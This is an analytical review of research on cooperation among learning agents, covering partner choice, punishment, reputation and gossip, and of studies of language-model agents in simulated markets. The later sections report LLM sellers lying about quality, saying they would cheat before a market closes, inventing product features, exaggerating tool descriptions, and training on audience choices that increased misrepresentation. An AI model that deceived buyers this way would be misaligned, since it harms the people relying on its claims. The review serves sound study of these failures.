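In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained agents to earn as much as possible for themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. If both agents cooperated, each earned 3, and if both defected, each earned 1. If only one defected, it earned 4 and its partner earned nothing. Before each game, every agent saw the others' latest moves and picked a partner. In a comparison condition with random pairing, agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped.

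With partner selection, the agents went through four phases. At first they had not learned to choose partners well, so cooperating did not attract partners and nearly everyone defected. After about 2,500 episodes (an episode is a block of games), they had learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, but mostly to exploit them. From about episode 5,000, more and more agents defected against partners that had just defected, and exploitation became less profitable. Mutual cooperation overtook exploitation at about episode 10,000, when 90 per cent of the agents chosen as partners had cooperated in their last game. After about 15,000 episodes, cooperation was common and mostly stable.

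Each agent responded only to its partner's last move, so it could learn just four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy that move, or do the opposite. Most agents ended up copying, which is tit-for-tat. This is partner control, because the game still takes place but the cheat gets less from it. The agents learned this control after partner choice had made cooperation rewarding enough to survive. In the usual tit-for-tat, a player retaliates for what its partner did to it, but here an agent could punish a partner for defecting against someone else.

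Retaliation may have mattered so much because agents could not refuse a partner that picked them. A defector that nobody chose could still pick a victim in every round, so it lost only the games that others would have started with it. If cooperators could have refused it, they might have needed to retaliate less.

Retaliating also made an agent less attractive as a partner, because its latest move was a defection and others could not tell that it had been punishing a cheat. Agents that always cooperated avoided this loss and earned the most once many others had learned to retaliate. This is second-order free riding, even though punishing carried no fee. If every agent had switched to unconditional cooperation, any defector could have exploited them again.

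Agents that acted randomly more often went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end, since random defections hurt cooperators. Agents that acted randomly too rarely did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

### When the option to leave helps

*Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado, 2023) studies only two agents, which makes the effect of leaving easier to see. Each agent decided whether to connect with the other before they played. If either declined, both earned nothing in that round. Connected agents earned 1 each if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 and the other lost 1.

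Two agents that learned everything from scratch ended up defecting, even when they could disconnect in every round. The researchers then programmed one agent to disconnect after the other defected and reconnect after it cooperated. Cooperation still did not develop, because the programmed agent could still defect and did so. With these payoffs, two defectors also earn no more together than apart, so neither loses anything when the other leaves.

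The option to leave did help when the researchers made one agent always cooperate. Without that option, its partner learned to exploit it. When the cooperator could disconnect in every round, it learned to connect 63 per cent of the time with a partner that had just cooperated and 40 per cent of the time with one that had just defected. Mutual cooperation dipped about halfway through the 200,000 episodes and then recovered. Being able to disconnect only every other round was not enough. A programmed tit-for-tat agent brought about cooperation in most runs even when neither agent could leave.

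When there are only two agents, one that leaves has nobody else to go to. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a population, where an agent that leaves can meet someone new. Each agent cooperates with some probability, which it raises if cooperating tends to bring higher rewards. Cooperating gives the partner *b* and makes the agent forgo *c*. The rules for staying or leaving are fixed. If pairs always stay together, or always separate, the population ends up defecting.

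If pairs stay together only after both have cooperated, the result depends on how much the agents differ. With two rounds per episode, cooperation initially grows on average if

*b* × (variance of the agents' cooperation rates) > 2*c*.

Suppose half of the population cooperates 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated, and that partner is probably from the cooperative half. The agent's next partner, kept or new, will therefore cooperate with a probability of 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the agent had defected and drawn a stranger. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.1, this increase of 16 percentage points is worth 0.48, which is more than the 0.2 that the agent gives up by cooperating in both rounds. If all agents cooperated half of the time, a partner that had just cooperated would be no more likely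 than a stranger to cooperate in the next round, and cooperation would decline.

The opposite rule, under which only pairs of defectors have to stay together, also works in the two-round case, because an agent that defects risks being stuck with another defector. Neither rule makes everyone cooperate. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the population split into a cooperative cluster and a defecting one. Larger learning steps could create enough variety for a cooperative cluster to form even if all agents started out the same.

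These agents send no messages and know nothing about a new partner, so they have no signal to falsify. New partners also do not go through the opening phase of reduced payoffs that deters cheats in the model of repeated dealings.

### Six combinations of punishment and selection

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, also let agents give up some of their own reward to punish others. An agent can punish its own partner ("direct punishment") or an agent from a game it did not play in ("third-party punishment"). The study compared direct punishment, third-party punishment and both together, each with and without partner selection. With selection, every agent picks a partner at the start of an episode and plays every round of the episode with it. In the main experiments, five agents played 2,000 episodes of ten rounds,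 and Dasgupta and Musolesi repeated each experiment twenty times.

Each agent can see every other agent's reputation, a running total of points for past conduct. An agent that punishes another loses 10, and the target loses 3. If the target is a defector, the punisher also receives a bounty of 7 in one version of the simulation and 12 in the other.

| Action | Change in the agent's reputation | Net reward from punishing, bounty of 7 | Net reward from punishing, bounty of 12 |
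|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +1 | – | – |
| Defect | −1 | – | – |
| Punish a defector | +2 | −3 | +2 |
| Punish a cooperator | −3 | −10 | −10 |

With the larger bounty, all six combinations led to cooperation. Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most and started cooperating fastest, but had the lowest total reward. Direct punishment with partner selection produced the highest total reward, although slightly fewer agents cooperated.

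The difference came largely from "unjust" punishment, meaning the punishment of cooperators. For about the first 140 episodes, agents with direct punishment punished many cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. But defectors were still common, so these agents had many chances to learn that punishing defectors increased their reward and punishing cooperators did not. Cooperation rose sharply at around episode 350. By episode 475 these populations were punishing less than any of the others, which saved them a lot of reward. The lower rate of punishment also reduced the pressure on the remaining defectors, who made up about 10 per cent of agents in populations that could also select partners.

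Populations with third-party punishment started to cooperate earlier but never stopped punishing some cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became rare before all the agents had learned whom to punish. They also cite a study by Köster and colleagues in which "silly rules" that benefit nobody reduced unjust punishment, apparently by making it easier for agents to learn which acts others will punish. Each unjust punishment reduces total reward by 13, since the punisher loses 10 and the cooperator 3. Populations with both kinds of punishment had twice as many opportunities to make this mistake.

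Partner selection made a smaller difference. It increased cooperation under direct punishment and smoothed out cycles in which defection rose and punishment brought it down again. Under third-party punishment it slightly delayed cooperation, perhaps because the agents had more to learn.

### Who pays the punisher

With the smaller bounty, punishing a defector reduced the punisher's payoff by a net 3. None of the six populations learned to punish, and all ended up defecting. Dasgupta and Musolesi had expected reputation and partner selection to solve this second-order free riding problem, because an agent that punished defectors gained two reputation points and could attract more partners.

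One possible reason for the failure is delay. Punishing lowers the punisher's reward immediately, but it can attract partners only at the start of the next episode, when agents choose again. The agents discount future rewards by a tenth per round, so a benefit ten rounds away counts for only about a third of its value. By contrast, a paper wasp that attacks a bluffer can gain a higher rank immediately. Attracting partners is also of little benefit to the agents when most of those partners defect.

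The success of the larger bounty also depends on where the bounty comes from. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare it to a justice system that lets punishers take an offender's property. But a punisher receives 12 while the offender loses only 3, so the simulation creates at least 9 and counts it in total reward. If the whole bounty came out of the population's rewards, punishing a defector would reduce total reward by 13, as much as punishing a cooperator. Direct punishment would probably still produce the highest total at the end, because populations that use it punish least.

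None of the six combinations has partner selection without punishment, so the study cannot directly compare choice with control. When Dasgupta and Musolesi removed both in a separate test, all the agents defected, even though they could see reputations and past moves. The experiments with the smaller bounty come closer to testing selection alone, since the agents stopped punishing. The populations with selection still failed to cooperate, whereas Anastassacos and colleagues' agents learned to. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents defected for most of their first 2,500 episodes, longer than Dasgupta and Musolesi's entire runs. But an episode involves a different amount of play in each study, and Dasgupta and Musolesi report that 2,000 episodes were enough for behaviour to settle.

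Selection is also weak in this study because an agent cannot refuse a partner that picks it, as in the earlier study. A known defector can therefore choose a cooperator and play ten rounds with it.

Dasgupta and Musolesi designed their reputation score to be harder to exploit than a record of one move. They point out that if others see only an agent's latest move, the agent can cooperate occasionally to attract a cooperative partner and then exploit that partner. A running total makes this harder, since one cooperative move no longer hides many defections. But an agent with a high total can defect quite a few times before it looks worse than the others, like the postcard dealer with 2,000 positive ratings on eBay.

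The scores cannot be false because Dasgupta and Musolesi assume that every agent receives complete and honest information about the others, and the simulation determines who deserved punishment. If the bounty depended on the punisher's own report, a punisher that falsely reported a cooperator as a defector would gain 2 instead of losing 10.

Letting agents see reputations while deciding whether to punish caused defection to take over, even when the reputations were accurate. Punishment worked better when it depended only on the latest moves.

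### Networks and longer records

More information about possible partners can also help cheats. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 agents that saw their opponent's recent moves. In the first set of experiments, the program matched each agent with a random neighbour in a network for each game. Agents defected more when they had more neighbours. In networks with links placed at random, most populations ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents was above 20 per cent.

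An agent with many neighbours rarely meets opponents with the same strategy several times in a row. Son and colleagues compare this to valuing future rewards less, which weakens tit-for-tat just as a smaller chance of another round does. Defection also increased when fewer steps separated the agents, even if the average number of neighbours stayed the same. Defecting strategies could then spread faster.

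In the second set of experiments, agents could pick any other agent as a partner and saw its last one, five or ten moves. The number of moves they saw made no significant difference to cooperation after 200,000 rounds. However, mutual cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds when agents saw only one move, whereas it took about 100,000 rounds to reach its highest level when they saw five or ten.

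The longer records helped defectors choose their victims. An agent that always cooperates has almost no defections in its record, while one that retaliates has some. Defectors could therefore pick the unconditional cooperators and avoid the retaliators, which they could not do after seeing only one move. Exploitation declined once most of the agents with cooperative records had learned to retaliate.

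Adding each agent's identity to a one-move record reduced mutual cooperation to below 30 per cent of games. Son and colleagues attribute this to defectors having less to learn than cooperators. Nobody picks a known defector, so it plays only with the agent it has chosen and needs to learn only how to exploit that one. A popular cooperator meets many partners and has to learn separately which of them to retaliate against. With records of five or ten moves, agents could judge others by their conduct instead of learning about each one individually, and mutual cooperation rose above 50 per cent.

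These records are all accurate, but they can mislead because they omit the opponent's moves. An attempt to exploit a cooperator and retaliation against a cheat both appear as defections.

### Reputations spread by gossip

Agents in a large population cannot observe everyone, so they may have to rely on what others tell them. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) study how far this information needs to travel. Each agent rates every other agent from −1 to 1 and updates the rating after seeing that agent behave well or badly. It then replaces its rating with the average of its own and its neighbours' ratings. A setting controls how far gossip reaches, from nobody to the whole population.

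In a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents, the program divided them into random groups of five before each round. Agents without reputations learned to defect. Agents with reputations cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, regardless of how far gossip spread. Wu and Silva suggest that the distance made little difference because the reshuffling soon let each agent see most of the others directly.

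This is evidence for partner control rather than partner choice, because agents cannot choose their groups and the program adds an agent's reputation directly to its reward. Among cooperators, an agent earns 2 from the game by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Adding reputation raises the cooperator's total to 3 if its reputation is perfect and lowers the defector's to 2 if its reputation is the worst possible. Cooperating therefore earns an agent more even if nobody treats agents with bad reputations differently.

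How widely gossip spread mattered more in a second game, Harvest, in which ten agents collect apples. The apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby, and not at all where agents have picked every one. An agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another from play. Without reputations, each agent ended up collecting about 50 apples per episode. With reputations, each collected more than 110, and they collected the most when gossip reached everyone.

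When gossip reached everyone, agents also aimed the beam more accurately at those with bad reputations, but their shares of apples became less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation may become everyone's target and spend so much time out of play that it has little chance to recover. Local gossip preserved most of the benefits without this inequality.

Wu and Silva assume that agents report their opinions truthfully, but acknowledge that agents could slander competitors or hide unfavourable facts about themselves. Simply averaging the reports offers little protection against such dishonesty. Suppose 13 agents hold the best possible opinion of another agent, while a fourteenth always reports the worst. If all 14 hear each other's reports and none makes new observations, the truthful agents' opinion falls from 1 to about 0 after ten exchanges. New observations would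 counteract the lie. Four agents see each player's move in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, but in Harvest an agent often acts out of sight of most others. A false report in Harvest could also expose its victim to attack, because agents don't damage their own reputations by firing at an agent with a bad one.

In other recent methods, agents learn how to judge one another instead of following fixed rules. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learn to rate their neighbours in ways that encourage cooperation, and cooperation rises without a central authority. But these ratings stay within fixed neighbourhoods. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) adds gossip, and its agents learn how much weight to give it. One test places a learning agent among others with fixed rules.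 The fixed-rule agents raise or lower an opponent's rating by 0.25 after each game. They also adopt the average change in their neighbours' ratings without checking it, so a neighbour's false rating would affect their own.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) tests whether an agent can discover reputation-based cooperation through learning alone. One agent rates another after they interact, and a future partner reads the rating. The learner faces opponents that follow fixed rules, so the experiment does not show whether raters would learn to lie if lying benefited them.

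*Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026) simulates agents that can lie and that try to maximise their own reputation for honesty. If others believe that an agent has made *m* honest and *n* dishonest statements, its reputation is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 2). Seven honest statements and one lie give a reputation of 0.8, which the agent can raise to 0.83 by persuading others that it has made nine honest statements and one lie.

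Receivers compare each message with what they already believe and with how surprising messages usually are, so the agents keep their exaggerations small. A liar estimates what the receiver believes and departs from it only slightly, gaining less from each lie but lowering the chance of being caught. New agents start with a reputation of 0.5, so an agent whose reputation has fallen below 0.5 would gain by returning under a new name.

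## Language-model sellers under ratings alone and with a forfeitable deposit

A language-model agent, in which a large language model decides what to say and do, can read the rules before its first sale, whereas reinforcement learning agents discover the consequences of cheating through thousands of trials. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents buy and sell in a simulated online market called TruthMarketTwin. In one version, buyers could only rate sellers (partner choice). In the other, sellers could also back a listing with a "truth warrant", a deposit that went to the buyer if the claim proved false (partner control).

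Each run had ten sellers and ten buyers, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and lasted ten rounds. A seller had $18 a round to spend on making goods, which cost $4 each at high quality and $2 at low quality. Goods advertised as high quality sold for a fixed $8, and those advertised as low quality for a fixed $3. A high-quality good was worth $12 to a buyer and a low-quality one $4, but buyers learned the true quality only after paying. They could then give the seller a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and everyone could see each seller's totals after a delay.

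| What the seller does | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high quality | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high quality | $6 | −$4 |
| Does so with a warrant, and the buyer successfully challenges it | −$2 | $3 |

### How often buyers must catch a lie

The deposit on a high-quality claim is $8. A buyer who receives a low-quality good can challenge the claim for $1, and the simulation, which has a record of the true quality, then gives the buyer the deposit. If *q* is the chance that a buyer successfully challenges a false claim, a false claim backed by the deposit earns the seller 6 − 8*q* dollars on average. This is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale when *q* is greater than 0.25.

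This comparison is for a single unit, but lying also lets a seller make more units, because $18 pays for nine low-quality goods and only four high-quality ones. A seller earns 9 × (6 − 8*q*) from nine lies sold under warranty and 16 from four honest sales. If it spends its whole budget on one or the other, honesty is more profitable only when *q* is greater than about 0.53.

Buyers have good reason to challenge because a successful challenge earns them $7 after the fee, which largely removes the problem of second-order free riding. The money comes from the liar, unlike most of the bounty in Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulation. A buyer who wins a challenge still ends up with $3, less than the $4 from an honest sale, so it has no reason to look for liars.

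### Fewer lies and more goods

Lei and colleagues ran each version of the market five times. The average number of false sales per run fell from 45.8 under ratings alone to 14.0 with warrants. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485. False sales varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 21.5 under ratings alone and 9.4 with warrants. Lei and colleagues treat the results only as directional evidence.

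Under ratings alone, about 17 per cent of the goods that sellers advertised as high quality were low quality, compared with just under 4 per cent with warrants. A buyer who acts on a claim gains $4 if it is true and loses $4 if it is false, so acting on these claims is worthwhile as long as more than half are true. The claims were honest signals by that test in both markets. The average gain from buying a good advertised as high quality was $2.60 under ratings alone and $3.70 with warrants.

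Sellers earned more with warrants, even though they told fewer profitable lies, because they produced more. The ten sellers could spend $1,800 on production over a run. Judging by the quantities sold, they spent about 64 per cent of this under ratings alone and 92 per cent with warrants. Buyers bought every unit offered in both markets, so sales rose because sellers chose to make more. Lei and colleagues instead suggest that sales rose because buyers responded to the warrants.

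This also means that no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. By the yardstick for partner choice, a seller with a bad record had nothing to lose, and it could also clear that record by re-entering the market under a new identity. The experiment is therefore a weak test of partner choice, because it compares a deposit with ratings that did not keep buyers away.

The sellers may not have realised this, since their instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers. A seller that spent its whole budget on lies could have earned $54 a round if everything sold. Sellers averaged about $12 a round under ratings alone and $16 with warrants.

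### Lying without a deposit

Sellers chose whether to attach a warrant. Since everything sold, a seller could still lie without attaching one, earn $6 and risk nothing. Lei and colleagues point out that a seller interested only in profit would have done that, so warrants should not have reduced its lying.

The reported totals suggest that no seller lost a deposit. In the market with warrants, sellers made 364.6 honest high-quality sales, 83 honest low-quality sales and 14 false ones per run. At $4, $1 and $6 of profit each, these sales add up to exactly the reported profit of $1,625.40. Buyers' gains also match the reported total without counting deposits or challenge fees. Unless the totals leave these payments out, the remaining false claims either carried no warrant or went unchallenged.

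If so, no seller learned from losing a deposit, and lying fell because of the announced rules or the way the instructions described them. In the warrant market, the instructions stated the penalties for misleading claims and explained that a warrant signals the seller's confidence to buyers. The instructions for the other market had no such passage.

Lei and colleagues also sorted the sellers' written reasoning by topic. Under ratings alone, sellers wrote mostly about repairing trust after bad ratings. With warrants, they wrote mostly about quality and truthful marketing. Lei and colleagues conclude that enforcement changes how the agents reason as well as what they do. But a language model whose instructions discuss honest advertising is likely to write about it whatever its strategy. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a more capable model might notice sooner that it can lie without posting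 a deposit.

### What sellers say they would do

In the market with ratings alone, Lei and colleagues questioned every seller in every round about ways to exploit the rating system. Each question offered an exploitative option and an honest or patient one, and the sellers did not remember the questions afterwards. The shares choosing the exploitative option were:

| Situation | Share |
|---|---|
| The market is about to close for good | 100% |
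| The seller has many bad reviews and can start again with a clean record | 63% |
| The market has just opened and buyers know nothing about the seller | 43% |
| The seller can cut prices to gain a good reputation quickly | 23% |
| Bad ratings take some time to appear | 16% |

Every seller said it would switch to low quality in the last round, much as some human sellers on eBay seem to cheat before they leave. But the sellers were answering hypothetical questions, some of them leading. In the question about starting again, sellers were told that they had earned many bad reviews through fraud, whether or not they had. The question about price cuts described an option that sellers in this market did not have.

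The sellers' behavior only partly matched their answers. They re-entered the market 10.6 times per run of 100 seller turns. But in the main comparison under ratings alone, they sold 48.2 low-quality goods in the first round and then only 10 to 13 a round, with no surge at the end. If all ten had switched to low quality in the last round, they could have produced up to 90 low-quality goods. The count of low-quality sales includes goods that sellers described honestly, so it could hide some switching from honest to false descriptions. However, sellers discussed deception more in their written reasoning in rounds 8 to 10.

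Under ratings alone, sellers in the runs with these questions listed 131.6 low-quality goods as high quality, almost three times as many as in the main comparison. Lei and colleagues do not explain the difference, though it is larger than the reduction they attribute to warrants.

### Messages about financial pressure

Lei and colleagues also tested whether warrants still work when sellers are under financial pressure. At the start of a run, they posted a message to the sellers about higher platform fees, a price war or an overdue loan. The sellers could also write to one another, which they could not do in the main comparison, according to most of the paper's descriptions.

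| Message to sellers | False sales, ratings alone | False sales, with warrants | Buyers' gain, ratings alone | Buyers' gain, with warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main comparison) | 45.8 | 14.0 | $776 | $1,485 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | $1,432 | $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | $1,351 | $1,450 |
| Overdue loan | 9.6 | 1.0 | $1,447 | $1,565 |

Warrants nearly eliminated lying after the messages about fees and debt, but hardly reduced it after the one about a price war. Lei and colleagues' explanation is that a price war squeezes profit margins and so makes honesty less attractive, but the message changed no prices or costs in the simulation, so the sellers were reacting to the text alone. In the price-war run with warrants, they also sold far more low-quality goods honestly than in the other runs with warrants (197 compared with 67 to 83), so the mention of cheaper competitors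 may simply have steered them towards cheaper goods.

More surprisingly, sellers under ratings alone made fewer than ten false sales per run when they had received bad news and could talk to one another, compared with 45.8 in the main comparison. This drop was larger than the one with warrants, although the sellers' messages were not binding. Lei and colleagues introduced the bad news and the communication together, so their results cannot show which mattered. Either way, a change unrelated to enforcement seems to have affected lying at least as much as the deposit did.

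### How a deposit helps buyers choose

A voluntary deposit works better if buyers avoid sellers who don't post one. Lei and colleagues show how this would work with purely self-interested buyers. Under ratings alone, such buyers expect every high-quality claim to be false and refuse to buy goods sold as high-quality, because a false claim would cost them $4. Sellers can then only sell low-quality goods honestly, for $9 a round.

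With warrants, buyers can accept high-quality claims that carry a deposit and refuse those that don't. An honest seller posts the deposit because it will get the money back. A lying seller loses $2 on each sale if it posts a deposit and the buyer challenges the claim, and it finds no buyers if it doesn't post one. If deposits do not use up the production budget, an honest seller can now earn $16 a round from four high-quality goods. Because the penalty deters lying, buyers can also use the deposit to choose a seller without knowing anything about its past.

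The deposit is tied to a claim rather than a seller's name, so a seller who lies cannot avoid forfeiting it by re-entering under a new name. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) identify two ways in which simulated markets of language-model agents fail. One is a related trick, "Sybil deception", which uses multiple false identities.

The GPT-4o buyers bought everything, so they did not punish sellers for leaving out a warrant, but human buyers do seem to. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, report that staked claims limited deception in an experiment with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of sales. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a draft by the same team, describes an experiment of the same size in which each participant bought from seven seller programs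 over seven rounds. Half of the participants saw only ratings, and the other half also saw which products carried a warrant. The sellers advertised every product as high quality and charged 10, or 12 with a warrant.

The draft's estimates compare products from sellers with the same rating. In the market without warrants, each product sold an average of 0.37 units per round. In the market with warrants, products that carried one averaged 0.49 units and those that didn't averaged 0.19. Warranted products also made their first sale about three rounds earlier than unwarranted ones in the same market. Buyers therefore used the deposit to choose partners, turning away from sellers who would not stake money on their claims.

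This evidence is more about buyers than sellers. Lei and colleagues describe the sellers in the conference paper as language models, but the sellers in the draft followed fixed scripts. The only script described as always posting a warrant was also the only one that never lied, so the experimenters had partly built in the link between warrants and honesty. The draft also reports that false claims became less common, but it gives no statistical test of the decline.

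Buyers in the market with warrants ended up worse off. A high-quality product was worth 14 to them, so they gained 4 without a warrant and only 2 with one. A low-quality product was worth 6, but if it was warranted, the deposit of 8 still left them with a gain of 2, before the fee for a challenge. The warrant worked like insurance, worth buying only if fewer than 75 per cent of unwarranted claims were true. Total sales were 11.4 per cent lower, because buyers had the same amount to spend and warranted products cost more. Some buyers challenged true claims in the hope of winning the deposit, and lost the fee.

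People also voluntarily take responsibility for claims when they are not selling anything. *Truth warrants*, a Boston University dissertation, reports three large studies in which social media users could accept financial liability for the accuracy of news they shared. It found that this option improved the quality of the news they shared and made news seem more accurate.

### Expert services that buyers cannot fully judge

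A deposit is of little use if buyers cannot tell that a claim was false. A car owner may never learn whether an expensive repair was necessary, or whether the mechanic did it. Economists call such services "credence goods". *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market for them with GPT-5.1, a newer model than GPT-4o.

Four experts compete for four consumers, each equally likely to have a big or a small problem. Only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer. A consumer who stays out of the market gets an outside option of 1.6.

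An expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive treatment for a small problem, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. A consumer can infer that it received the cheap treatment if its problem remains, but if the problem is solved, the consumer cannot tell whether it paid for a more expensive treatment than it needed or received.

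When the market lasted a single round and had no further rules, consumers almost always stayed away unless the researchers had instructed the experts to maximise the combined payoff of both sides. Experts instructed to be selfish or given no goal always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price.

Erlei and Meub then let the same agents meet for 16 rounds. In half of these markets, consumers could recognise experts they had used before, but not see how those experts had treated anyone else. Prices fell and most consumers entered the market, but experts with selfish instructions or no stated goal continued to cheat by giving the cheap treatment for most big problems, whether or not consumers could recognise them.

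When experts were instructed to be selfish, recognition reduced consumers' combined income over 16 rounds from 160 to 55, below the 102 they could have earned by staying out. When experts had no stated goal, recognition raised consumers' income from 103 to 184. The share of big problems that received the cheap treatment also fell in that case, but only from almost all to 87 per cent.

The language-model consumers chose among experts mainly by price. An expert that attracted anyone usually attracted about three of the four consumers. In an experiment with people by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter (2011), which used almost the same market, the figure was about 1.5. Letting those people recognise experts reduced the use of the cheap treatment for big problems from 73 to 64 per cent and overcharging from 79 to 62 per cent. Partner choice rewards sellers for whatever buyers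 look for, and the language-model consumers pressed experts much harder to lower prices than to be honest.

Consumers also overlooked a useful signal in the prices. In another version of the single-round market, experts could charge only for the treatment they gave. Selfish experts asked on average 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one, which gave them a profit of 3 either way and no reason to choose the wrong one, but no consumer went to them. Experts with no stated goal asked 4 and 7 on average and earned more from the cheap treatment. Every consumer went to them, even though these experts planned to give the cheap treatment regardless of the problem.

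Changing the experts' goals worked much better than letting consumers recognise them. In the 16-round markets without further rules, experts told to care about fairness or the combined payoff gave the cheap treatment for fewer than 7 per cent of big problems. But those that maximised the combined payoff charged so little that they lost money on average, so a business probably wouldn't instruct its selling agent this way.

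Liability, which required experts to solve every consumer's problem, also ended this kind of cheating. Erlei and Meub tested it only in single-round markets. All consumers entered these markets under liability, whatever the experts' instructions. Experts with selfish instructions or no stated goal still overcharged when they could, but this only shifted money from consumers to experts. These experts charged about 8 on average, which left consumers with a gain of 2, slightly more than they would have got by staying out.

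The simulation enforced liability by preventing experts from giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, so consumers never had to detect or prove a violation. In a real market, an expert could break the rule, and someone would have to establish what the problem had been and collect the penalty. A consumer whose problem remains unsolved has some evidence, but one who was overcharged for a solved problem may have none.

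## Markets where buyers prefer the false listing, and a penalty based on complaints

Partner choice can encourage lying when buyers choose sellers by their claims, because a seller that invents attractive features wins customers from one that lists only real ones, at least until buyers find out. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models two listings for the same product, one honest and one with false features added, and asked them to pick the better value. Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the dishonest listing 80 per cent of the time when it had one false feature, and at least 90 per cent when it had several. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it at least 95 per cent of the time, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B almost always did.

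These buyers saw only the listings and prices, so they could not tell which features were real. Picking the padded listing did them little harm in itself, because both listings described the same product. Invented features harm buyers when they lead them to pass over a better product.

Tang, Bai and colleagues measured that loss with real products in *Toolflation* (2026). They took ten tools for looking up Amazon data from an online software store and ran each one in advance on 360 questions, such as the price or bestseller rank of a particular item. The best tool could answer 92 per cent of the questions and four tools could answer none. An AI agent wrote each tool's description, and a buying agent read all ten and picked a tool for each question. The buyer had no memory of earlier results and no ratings to consult.

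Tang and colleagues gave the sellers one instruction, which was to get their tools selected more often. Each seller saw a real sample of its tool's output, its rivals' descriptions, and how often buyers had picked each tool in the previous round. Five current models were tested as sellers, and all five came to write descriptions that exaggerated what their tools could do. Four exaggerated only mildly, and buyers got about as many answers as before.

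The fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, exaggerated so much that about half of what its descriptions claimed was missing from the samples the sellers had seen. The sellers also copied the most popular descriptions, until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and usually took the first in the list. The share of Amazon questions that buyers got answered fell from almost 90 per cent to about 30, close to the 28 per cent they would have got by choosing at random. The best tool's share of the choices fell from 63 to 11 per cent. On Amazon and in a similar market for Instagram data, buyers came to choose tools that could answer almost nothing between a quarter and two-fifths of the time, although no buyer had picked them at the start. Buyers gained almost nothing by acting on the descriptions, which were therefore no longer honest signals.

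### Instructions to be honest

One remedy is to tell sellers to be honest. In a shorter run of the Amazon market, Tang and colleagues added one sentence asking sellers to claim only what their tool returned, and the Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly.

Yang and colleagues had much less success. Their sellers knew some of a product's real features and could add others to the listing. The fabrication rate is the share of these additions that the product's full catalogue record does not support. Under competitive pressure it was 63 to 80 per cent, even though the sellers were told to list only genuine features. The researchers tried six wordings, including a polite request, a strict ban and a checklist. Only a warning that false claims would bring complaints and damage the seller's reputation made a large difference. With that warning and an instruction to win at all costs, the rate was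 48 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini and 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but still 81 per cent for Gemma and 72 per cent for Llama.

Part of the contrast probably comes from how Yang and colleagues pressured the sellers. In one version of the prompt, they told the seller that beating competitors was its "ONLY objective". In the other, they warned that leaving out any feature a top rival listed would lose the sale, and ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers". Their sellers therefore had contradictory orders, whereas Tang and colleagues' sellers had a single goal and one limit on how to pursue it. Yang and colleagues also used older models, from 2024 and 2025.

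A marketplace cannot rely on such instructions, because the company that runs a seller writes them. If exaggeration wins customers, the company has a reason to leave out the honesty sentence.

### Training on buyers' choices

Buyers' preferences can also change a seller through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience picked the better of two versions, and the researchers trained the model on the winners. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

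After training with comments, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's about 56 per cent of the time. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, a 14 per cent relative increase but a small absolute one. In their summary, El and Zou pair this 14 per cent with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by less than 6 per cent.

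Some of the other changes were larger. Disinformation in Llama's election messages rose from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent. In Qwen's social media posts it nearly tripled, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, but in Llama's posts it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. By El and Zou's count, harmful content increased in nine out of ten cases.

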